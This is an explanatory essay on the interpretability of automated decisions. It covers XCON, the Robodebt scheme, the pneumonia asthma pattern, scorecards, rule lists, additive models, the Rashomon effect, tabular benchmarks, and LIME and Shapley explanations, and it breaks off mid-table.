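Even well-justified rules become hard to follow when there are thousands of them. Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule-based system called XCON, originally R1, to configure the computer systems it sold. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so difficult to change that the company developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

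Rules are harder to interpret when they interact. Suppose the lender adds a second rule, which approves anyone who has been a customer for ten years. Both rules are clear, but the decision for a ten-year customer who earns 32,000 and owes 40% of it depends on which rule takes priority. A system with 6,200 rules has about 19 million pairs to check for such conflicts.

The trace of a single decision may be short, because it lists only the rules the program used. But an auditor, or a programmer who wants to know what a new rule will disrupt, also has to understand the rules the trace leaves out.

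### Robodebt

A system with a very simple rule can also be opaque. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, some of them from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", spreading a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. It then based debts on the difference between this average and the income people had reported while receiving benefits, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

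For example, a woman might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and live on benefits for the second half. She correctly reports earning $2,000 a fortnight while working and nothing afterwards. Averaging turns this into $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she was on benefits. She appears to have concealed $13,000 of income, and the scheme calculates a debt from it.

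The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of income averaging "neither produced accurate results" nor complied with the law on calculating income. Averaging works only for people whose earnings hardly vary. Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

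Anyone could follow this calculation. A trace would have made the mistake obvious to the woman in the example, because it would have shown 1,000 dollars of income in a fortnight when she knew she had earned nothing. But someone told only the total debt has to work out that averaging produced it, and then find payslips that may be several years old to show when she earned the money.

Government ministers did not get a clear account either. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the commission found that the proposal to Cabinet was misleading and did not disclose the plan to use averaging.

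People eventually found out how the scheme worked, but this didn't stop it quickly. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary of the inquiry, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals also ruled against averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

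## What changes when a learned model replaces written rules?

Somebody chose Robodebt's bad income-averaging rule, so a royal commission could ask who and why. A learned model's patterns come from past data and a training objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the share of past cases the model predicts correctly. An inquiry into one of these patterns would have no author to question.

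Suppose the lender drops its written rules and trains a model on its past loans. The model has only two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant's debt is high, and whether she has missed a payment. It learns these risks of default:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt not high | 5% | 15% |
| High debt | 10% | 40% |

The system refuses anyone with a risk above 20%. The applicant has high debt and a missed payment, so it refuses her.

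The written rule "refuse anyone with both high debt and a missed payment" could produce the same decisions. Whoever wrote it would have had some reason to single out that combination, even if only a hunch. The learned model's figure is 40% because about 40% of past borrowers with both problems defaulted.

The combination of high debt and a missed payment decides this case. High debt adds 5 percentage points to the risk of someone with a clean record, but 25 points to the risk of someone who has missed a payment. If the system had just added the two effects, as the lender's points formula did, the applicant's risk would have been 5 + 5 + 10 = 20%, and the system would have approved her.

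### From four cells to a billion

Anyone can read a table that covers every combination of two yes-or-no features, because it has only four cells. With 30 features the table has 2^30 cells, or just over a billion, and reading one per second would take 34 years.

Written rules and a learned model that use the same 30 yes-or-no features must cover the same number of combinations. But a single written rule, such as one that rejects any applicant with high debt and missed payments, can settle a quarter of them regardless of the other 28 features. A learned model may not contain any rule like this, because any feature can change the effect of any other.

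Past loans can't fill all the cells either. Records of 100,000 loans would fill fewer than one in 10,000 of them. For the rest, the model's estimate depends on how the training procedure generalises from other cases, and the lender has no matching loan to check it against.

### Who chooses the drivers

People still make many of the choices in a learned model. One example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, described in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). The hospital records held more than 250 pieces of information per patient, and clinical experts picked 46 that they knew or suspected were linked to death. The researchers also had to define survival, and counted patients as survivors if they left hospital alive or were still alive there after 60 days.

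The researchers then used eight methods to build models from these features. They list the features for seven of the models, which used between 6 and 46 each. Only five features appeared in all seven, and one model left out the patient's age. Yet all eight models had error rates within one percentage point of each other on the study's main measure. If a doctor had asked why one model left out age, the only answer would have been about how its search procedure worked, because there was no medical reason.

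People also choose the training objective, and this choice can matter more than the features. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used the same records to train sets of if-then rules that sorted patients into low and high risk. When they weighted both kinds of mistake equally, the rules classified about 90% of the test patients correctly. But of the 451 patients who died, the rules labeled 422 low risk. When the researchers weighted that mistake 30 times as heavily as the opposite one, the new rules labeled only 15 of those patients low risk, although overall accuracy fell to 45%.

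Someone can explain the objective a learned model was given, such as why a missed death counts 30 times as much as an unnecessary admission. But the explanation for any single pattern in the model is always that it helped to meet that objective on past cases. With a written rule, it makes sense to ask what the person who wrote it was thinking. Written rules still aren't always better in practice, since the manager who set a 35% debt limit may have guessed the number and then left the company.

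### Secrecy, skill and scale

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Burrell gives three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reached a decision. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret. People may lack the technical skill to read it. Or a learned model may be so large and complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) build on this classification and argue that secrecy and lack of skill are not unique to machine learning. The lender could hide its four-cell table as easily as a neural network, and lenders wanted to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the system long before they had learned models. Disclosure is enough if secrecy is the only obstacle, and an applicant who can't read code can ask someone who can to explain it.

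Neither remedy works when the model itself is too complicated. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot work out in their heads how it would behave. They list four mathematical properties that affect this:

- In a linear model, each extra thousand of income changes the score by the same amount.
- In a monotonic model, extra income may help a little or a lot, but it never switches from helping to hurting.
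- In a continuous model, a tiny change in income never causes a sudden jump in the score.
- Dimensionality is the number of features, and people lose track of how they interact as the number grows.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, makes a similar distinction based on who doesn't know the reason for a decision. If a bank could find out why its system refused a customer but doesn't tell her, he calls the opacity shallow. If the bank's own analysts don't know why, it is the standard "black box" problem. A law requiring banks to give reasons can fix shallow opacity, but it can't fix the black box problem, because the bank has no reasons to give.

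### Patterns that people can read but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas mainly argue that a model can be easy to follow and still make no sense. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. If the lender's table had "eats grapefruit" instead of "high debt", the applicant could read it just as easily, but she wouldn't know why grapefruit should matter. Selbst and Barocas call such patterns nonintuitive.

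People often respond by demanding that models use causes rather than mere correlations. Selbst and Barocas doubt this would help, because the real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. What someone does may depend on their mood, how they slept and what they ate. Selbst and Barocas think people who make this demand really want patterns that fit a familiar story, even though such stories can be wrong.

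People judging whether a model's patterns are acceptable can use intuition to recognize the obviously good and obviously bad ones. But much of the value of machine learning is in finding true patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition doesn't help them judge those. Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. These records would help an auditor judge whether the developers took care. If a model predicted loan defaults from the fruit people eat at breakfast, the records might explain why the developers collected that data, but probably not why people who eat grapefruit default.

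Selbst and Barocas distinguish nonintuitive patterns from counterintuitive ones, which contradict what people expect. The pneumonia project's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death was counterintuitive, and it stood out because doctors had a firm belief about asthma. They might easily have missed an equally dangerous rule about a blood test on which they had no opinion.

### How the asthma rule came to light

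Cooper and colleagues used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. A typical rule predicted death if the patient's systolic blood pressure was below 60. The learning program produced 738 rules, and a second program selected between 90 and 427 of them for each version of the model. When rules made conflicting predictions for a patient, the model added up the strengths of the rules on each side. The result looked like a rule-based system, and people could read its rules one at a time, but no person had written them.

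Caruana and colleagues recount that this method produced the asthma rule on one of the project's datasets. The project's neural networks learned from the same kind of records, in which asthmatics did well because of intensive care. The networks had almost certainly picked up the pattern too, but no one could have found it by looking at them. The network in the 1997 study had about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues already listed the difficulty of inspection as a weakness of neural networks.

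The networks were the most accurate models in the project. Caruana and colleagues compare them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, and on the 14,199 patients the gap was about 0.02. The team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

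The team decided against using the neural networks because it worried that they had learned similar patterns it didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that it was safe to send them home. The asthma problem itself could be fixed, and logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk.

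Caruana, who worked on the project, gave this account of the decision some twenty years later. The papers from 1995 and 1997 do not mention the asthma rule. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in 2015 when they trained a new, readable model on the same 14,199 patients.

The new model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. The original team had not noticed either problem, even though its rules were readable. Readable rules made it possible to find dangerous patterns, but someone still had to look at the right one and recognise the danger.

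### Accuracy on past records

An accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma rule. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care. The rule made predictions on those records more accurate, so removing it would probably have lowered the score.

Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them matches the records. If hospitals use that prediction to send 1,000 of these patients home, 200 of them die instead of 50.

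The test measured how well the model predicted deaths among patients treated in hospital, but doctors needed to know which patients would be safe without that treatment. Cooper and colleagues recognized this gap and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but asthmatics were an exception.

More records from the same hospitals would not have helped, because they would only have confirmed that asthmatics did well there. When Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of different sizes, the error rate barely improved beyond about 3,000 patients. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have produced the ideal data, but the researchers rejected this as unethical. They instead suggested a trial that would randomly give some doctors access to the model and compare how their patients and other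 doctors' patients fared.

Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict how patients will fare under their usual care. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on that care.

### Correcting and retraining

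If a written rule is wrong, someone can rewrite it. The pneumonia team could correct their logistic regression model almost as easily, by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or a positive number. But they could not determine from the records how large a positive weight should be, so a doctor would have had to choose it. The corrected weight would then be a written rule inside a learned model, and the person who chose it could defend it.

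Caruana and colleagues list three possible repairs for the neural networks, all of which involve changing the data and retraining: leaving out the asthmatics, removing the asthma feature, or marking every asthmatic as having died. All three have drawbacks. Without the asthma feature, for instance, a network might have recovered part of the pattern from wheezing, which was also in the records. Marking every asthmatic as having died treats intensive care as if it were death.

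Retraining can also alter parts of a model that nobody meant to change. As with the weight on vaccination in the flu model, the effects that Caruana and colleagues found would shift if they added or removed a correlated feature and retrained their model. Suppose the lender adds a feature for recent job loss, which explains many of the missed payments in its records. The new model may then penalise a missed payment less, and the applicant could be approved with the same file, even though no one at the lender had reconsidered how much a missed payment should count.

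A model's decisions can also change the data for the next round of training. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that if hospitals had used the pneumonia model to decide who needed care, asthmatics would have received less aggressive treatment, and the model's predictions for them would have become wrong. Retraining on the new records might have corrected the pattern, but only after some of those patients had died.

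The lender has the opposite problem, because it no longer lends to people with both high debt and a missed payment. If their true risk fell to 15%, the lender would have no new loans to them from which to learn this. A lender using a written rule would also miss the change, but one that retrains its model every year might wrongly assume that the model is up to date.

### What the change gained

Learned models are much quicker to make than written rules. The pneumonia project's rule learner took about an hour per run on a 1990s workstation, and four runs produced 738 rules. MYCIN's developers took years to write almost 500, but they had more reason to believe each rule.

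Learned models can also use far more information than written rules. Caruana and colleagues' second case study predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and records of almost 200,000 patients. No team could write and maintain sensible rules for that many features. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.752, and a more complex model combining many decision trees reached 0.784.

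Recent credit data show a somewhat larger gain from complexity. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792, meaning that they ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid about 73% and 79% of the time, respectively.

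The network also treated groups less equally. Alcarva measured this with a ratio comparing how often a disadvantaged group and other applicants get a favourable decision, where 1 means equally often. The ratio was 0.67 even for logistic regression, which did not use sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, and 0.58 for the network. But a training method designed to reduce the disparity raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, both better than ordinary logistic regression achieved.

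Logistic regression is itself a learned model, so these figures show what lenders and hospitals gain from a more complex model, not from giving up written rules. One result from the pneumonia data comes closer to comparing written rules with a learned model. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided each continuous measurement into ranges by hand, such as ages 64–68 and 69–72. When Caruana and colleagues let their model learn its own curves from the raw numbers, its AUC was about 0.01 higher than with the experts' ranges.

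## Can a learned model be built so that people can read it?

Developers can make a learned model readable by restricting training to models that people can inspect. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the training objective as prediction error plus a penalty for complexity. A larger penalty gives a simpler model, so developers must decide how much accuracy they would give up for simplicity.

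### Scorecards

A scorecard assigns whole-number points to a few facts about a case and adds them up. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that predicts whether people will be arrested within three years of release. They get one point for having at least two prior arrests, another if the number reaches a higher threshold, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one if they were 18 to 24 at release. They lose a point if they were 40 or older. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73.1%.

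Fitting a scorecard the obvious way, by running logistic regression and rounding the weights, can ruin the model. Rudin and colleagues give an example with two large weights, 5.3 and 6.1, and many weights of about 0.3 or less. Rounding changes the large weights to 5 and 6 and the rest to zero, although the small weights may together matter a lot.

RiskSLIM, the program that produced the re-arrest scorecard, searches for whole-number points directly. It allows each fact between −10 and 10 points, and minimises

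average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)) + λ × number of facts with points

where y is 1 for people who were arrested again and −1 for the others. The first part is large when the score is confidently wrong. The second part charges a price, λ, for each fact, so a fact stays in only if it lowers the average error by at least that much. This is a hard search problem. In 2021 the best methods needed up to an hour for thousands of cases and tens of features. But one of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand, and hospitals now use a RiskSLIM scorecard in intensive care.

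### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a program tries in order, stopping at the first one that applies. A program called CORELS produced this list from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
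3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS chose the ages and numbers in this list, which looks like something a probation officer might have written. CORELS minimises the share of past cases that the list gets wrong, plus λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. It can also guarantee that no other list does better on this measure, because it uses theorems to rule out huge groups of lists without checking each one.

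Most programs that build decision trees pick the best first question, then the best next question on each branch, and never change an earlier choice, so they can miss a better tree. On a standard test problem, Rudin and colleagues show a tree built this way with 16 endpoints that classified 69% of new cases correctly. A program that optimised the whole tree found one with 9 endpoints that classified 73% correctly. So some of the poor reputation of small trees comes from how programs searched for them.

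### Additive models

Scorecards and short rules are crude when a feature's effect changes gradually. An additive model instead gives each feature its own curve, and can add functions for a few selected pairs of features:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + the sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over the chosen pairs

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to xₚ are the features, and each f is a function learned from the data. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the risk to one minus the risk. Developers add effects on this scale because any total converts back to a risk between 0 and 100%.

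The four groups in the lender's table of default risks show how this works:

| | Risk of default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | −2.944 |
| High debt only | 10% | −2.197 |
| Missed payment only | 15% | −1.735 |
| Both | 40% | −0.405 |

High debt alone raises the log-odds by 0.747, and a missed payment alone raises them by 1.209. Adding both to the starting value of −2.944 gives −0.988, which is a risk of about 27%. The observed risk was 40%, so the model needs a pair term of about 0.58 that applies only to people with both problems.

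Adding the same effects as plain percentages gave 20%, so how far two features seem to interact depends partly on the scale. The pair term still matters in practice. Without it, a lender that refused anyone above 30% would approve the applicant. (If the lender actually trained a model without the pair term, training would spread the error over all four groups, so the other three risks would be slightly wrong too.)

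A full table for 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion cells. An additive model needs a constant, one number for each feature, and one for each pair of features it uses, up to 435 pairs.

The best-known additive models with pair terms are explainable boosting machines, or EBMs. The training program fits a small decision tree on one feature to the remaining errors, then moves on to the next feature. After many rounds, it adds up each feature's trees into one curve, which people can plot. It then ranks pairs of features by how much each pair would reduce the remaining error and fits functions for the best ones, which people can view as heatmaps. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on pneumonia records was of this type.

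Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, points out that explainable boosting machines (EBMs) may give low priority to pairs of features that are predictive only in combination. For example, two biomarkers might predict a disease together but not separately. Krishnamoorthy's method scores pairs by how much more information they provide together than separately, and it outperformed all the methods it was compared with on datasets with this kind of pattern.

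### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An added explanation can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. Rudin also thinks black boxes usually aren't more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of past loans, so there is usually no gain in accuracy to make up for a less faithful explanation.

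Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet on the Florida data it was no more accurate than the three-rule list above. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 5% of forms with five. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges must allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know the charge is left out, which they could see if the model were readable.

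COMPAS is limited evidence against complex learned models because, as Rudin notes, experts designed it without a standard machine learning method, and people could probably read it if the company published it. A 2018 competition was a better test. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on the same data, and one team won a prize with an additive model.

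Readability can also improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in its data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and fix problems in the data.

Rudin proposes that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Companies have little reason to report this voluntarily, since few customers would pay for each prediction from a model short enough to fit on an index card.

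### Why a simple model might be as good

It may seem a lucky coincidence that simple models often do as well as complex ones, but there is a mathematical argument for expecting it. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman noted that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the group of models whose error is within some small amount ε of the best model's error. *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes it as

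R = {f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where F is the class of models under consideration, L is the error and f* is the best model.

If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) shows that under certain assumptions it must. We can picture each model as a point on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together. We assume that every complex model has a simple one within a mile. If the good models fill a region that contains a circle with a one-mile radius, the complex model at the centre has a simple neighbour inside the circle, and that neighbour is also good. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds that the region contains at least as many simple models as the number of such circles that fit in it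 without overlapping.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says outcomes have to be noisy for us to expect simple models to perform as well as complex ones. Outcomes are noisy when people with identical features can have different outcomes. Loans are an example, since 40% of borrowers with high debt and a missed payment defaulted and the rest repaid. Noise makes it harder for complex models to gain an advantage, because much of the extra detail they fit is chance. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, also argue that simpler model classes contain a larger share of good models than complex ones do.

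The other condition is that simple models can come close to complex ones. This fails if the outcome depends on combinations of features the simple form can't express. Krishnamoorthy's method, for instance, did worse on data where three or more features had to be considered together. Even when both conditions hold, the argument only gives a reason to think a good simple model exists, and finding it may take a lot of computation.

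The argument also depends on ε. A model one percentage point worse than the best may count as equally good to a researcher but not to a bank with a million borrowers.

Credit scoring provided an early example of a readable model matching a complex one. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman that all his models with between 27 and 36 features performed the same on test data. His detailed scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman, who believed that accuracy usually requires complexity, replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

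### Does readability cost accuracy?

Recent benchmarks on tabular data, where each case is a row of features, support Rudin in some settings but not all. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using health survey answers from 442,067 Americans. The best model had an AUC of 0.8440, an EBM had 0.8430 and logistic regression had 0.8405. If each person who had had a heart attack were paired at random with someone who had not, the EBM would rank about one more pair in every 1,000 the wrong way round than the best model would.

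The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Two features, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, could result from the heart attack, so a screening tool shouldn't use them. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

Krishnamoorthy also found small differences between methods on 40 datasets. The average AUC of Krishnamoorthy's own compact models was within 0.014 of that of tuned methods that add up many decision trees, and EBMs did slightly better than the compact models. However, 16 of the datasets were artificial and built to test interactions between features, which the compact models were designed to find.

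TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets, is less kind to readable models. It gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, explain that a method with a 400-point lead should win on ten datasets for each one it loses. These are some of the ratings at the end of October 2026, from Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*:

| Method | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
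|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (the leader) | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost (adds up many decision trees), tuned | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |

Given its lead over the EBM, XGBoost should perform better on about two datasets in three, though usually by a small margin. The EBM should outperform the linear model on more than four in five, so people who equate readable models with linear ones will overestimate how much performance is lost by making a model readable.

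The gap between EBMs and the leader is large and has grown. When Erickson and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *TabArena*, the top method led the best EBM entry by 277 points, enough to win about 83% of the time. By October 2026 the lead was 703 points, enough to win about 98% of the time. Foundation models had overtaken everything else, while the EBMs hadn't become much worse. Developers train these foundation models, which are neural networks, in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. Given a lender's past cases and a new application, the network predicts the outcome in one pass, without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers still have a very limited understanding of how these models compute predictions.

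In 2021 Rudin and colleagues wrote that neural networks generally had no advantage on tabular data. That is no longer true across TabArena. The theory about noise may still hold, because the benchmark mixes noisy problems with more predictable ones, and on the noisy heart attack data two foundation models did no better than the rest. But a lender can't assume that a readable model will be as accurate as an unreadable one.

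A lender has to compare models on its own data, and include good readable ones. Alcarva's neural network beat logistic regression by 0.058 on loan applications. That gap matters if logistic regression is the only alternative, but an additive model with pair terms might have closed part of it. The lender may also need to try several readable forms. When Billa et al. compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as default. Methods that aim for very small models also took much longer to train.

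### Images and free text

This argument doesn't fit images and free text well. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a model that used only five pixels would be simple but useless. Rudin also points out that object recognition has little noise, because a photo of a chair always shows a chair. A complex network can therefore keep improving where a credit model would soon be fitting noise. If the loan applicant writes a letter about her stay in hospital, a scorecard can use it only after a person or another model has turned it into features.

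Rudin's alternative for images is a network whose classifications can be explained by comparisons with its training images. To identify a bird, it finds parts of the photo that resemble parts of those images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These comparisons are part of the actual calculation, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But they are harder to read than a scorecard. We can see which patches the network matched, but it also learned its own measure of similarity, so we may not know why it scored them as alike.

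### Readable in form but hard to understand

Even on tabular data, a readable form doesn't ensure that anyone understands the model. An EBM with 30 features and 20 pair terms has 50 charts. A developer can study them one by one, but a loan officer can't combine them in his head. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven things at once. Krishnamoorthy objects that EBMs have no limit on their size. The compact models have 14 to 28 times fewer parts than the tree-based methods they nearly matched. Yet the smallest model isn't always the clearest. Rudin and colleagues suggest that a lender might do better to combine the results of several small models, such as one for length of credit and one for past defaults.

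The features may also be hard to understand. Most borrowers understand a calculated feature such as debt as a percentage of income, but few could interpret age multiplied by number of credit cards. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that preparing data for training can change the meaning or units of the inputs. If the lender rescales incomes so that the average is zero, the applicant's income of 32,000 might appear on a chart as −0.4. Rudin's claim about accuracy is explicitly about meaningful features, so somebody has to construct them.

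A clear chart can also lead people to mistake a correlation for a cause, as the asthma rule could have done. Suppose the lender's model shows risk falling as savings rise. The applicant might borrow 5,000 from her brother and deposit it in her savings, which would improve her score but leave her deeper in debt. The Rashomon effect is another reason for caution. If another model predicts defaults equally well without using savings, the first model's chart is poor evidence that savings matter.

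### Readable models and distrust

Rudin and colleagues say that readable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", so people may read a model and decide not to trust it. A 1928 scorecard for predicting which prisoners would violate parole counted it against a man if he was a "recent immigrant", and anyone who read it could object. The first rule in the Florida list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20 in the data, whatever he has done. A judge might reasonably refuse to use it, even though the list as a whole is as accurate as COMPAS.

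People can sometimes repair such faults once they have found them. With a single cut-off for everyone, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' EBM detected 89% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75% of the women. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about four percentage points, because other features were related to sex. Editing those terms and then adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about one point. But separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and also worked for XGBoost, so narrowing the gap didn't require a readable model.

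## What do explanations added after training show about a decision?

A lender whose model is too complicated to read can still test it by changing something in an application, running the model again and comparing the results. Most explanations added after training come from systematic versions of this test, which differ in what they change and how they summarise the results.

The lender's table of four default risks is a good test for these methods because we already know everything about that model. The risk is 5% with neither high debt nor a missed payment, 10% with high debt alone, 15% with a missed payment alone, and 40% with both. The applicant has both, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%.

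### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME. It relies on the hope that a complicated model behaves simply near any one case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. The software takes four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
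4. It fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features.

The simple model g is the one that minimises

sum over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

The loan model has only four possible cases, so we can use them all. Suppose the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the two cases with one problem removed have weights of 1/4, and the case with both removed has a weight of 1/16. The best fit is then

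risk = −7.8 + 21 for high debt + 26 for a missed payment

This gives the applicant a risk of 39.2%, which is nearly right. It gives someone with neither problem a risk of −7.8%, which is impossible, but LIME isn't meant to be accurate that far from the original case.

The explanation depends heavily on the choice of neighbourhood. If all four cases have equal weight, high debt adds 15 points and a missed payment adds 20, and the fitted risk for the applicant is 35% instead of 40%. The lender's model is the same in both calculations and doesn't determine which neighbourhood is right, so someone has to choose.

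Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may misrepresent the model if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum matches the model's outputs on the altered copies and showing users the result.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a prediction, we start from a comparison case and switch its features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. The size of each change can depend on the order of the switches, so we average each feature's changes over all possible orders.

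The comparison is someone with neither problem, whose risk is 5%. If we add high debt first, the risk rises to 10%, and the missed payment then raises it to 40%, so debt gets 5 points and the missed payment gets 30. If we add the missed payment first, it gets 10 points and debt gets 25. Averaging over the two orders gives debt 15 points and the missed payment 20, which together account for the whole 35-point rise.

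The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = sum over sets S of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With 30 features there are over half a billion such sets for each feature, so software usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample.

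Lundberg and Lee developed the best-known version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide a prediction among features that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's calculation produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights.

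This proof applies only after someone has chosen the comparison, and a different choice can completely change the Shapley values, so the proof does not make them the one correct explanation. The last row of this table assumes that 70% of past applicants had neither problem, 10% had only high debt, 10% had only a missed payment, and 10% had both.

| Comparison | Rise in risk to explain | Share for high debt | Share for missed payment |
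|---|---|---|---|
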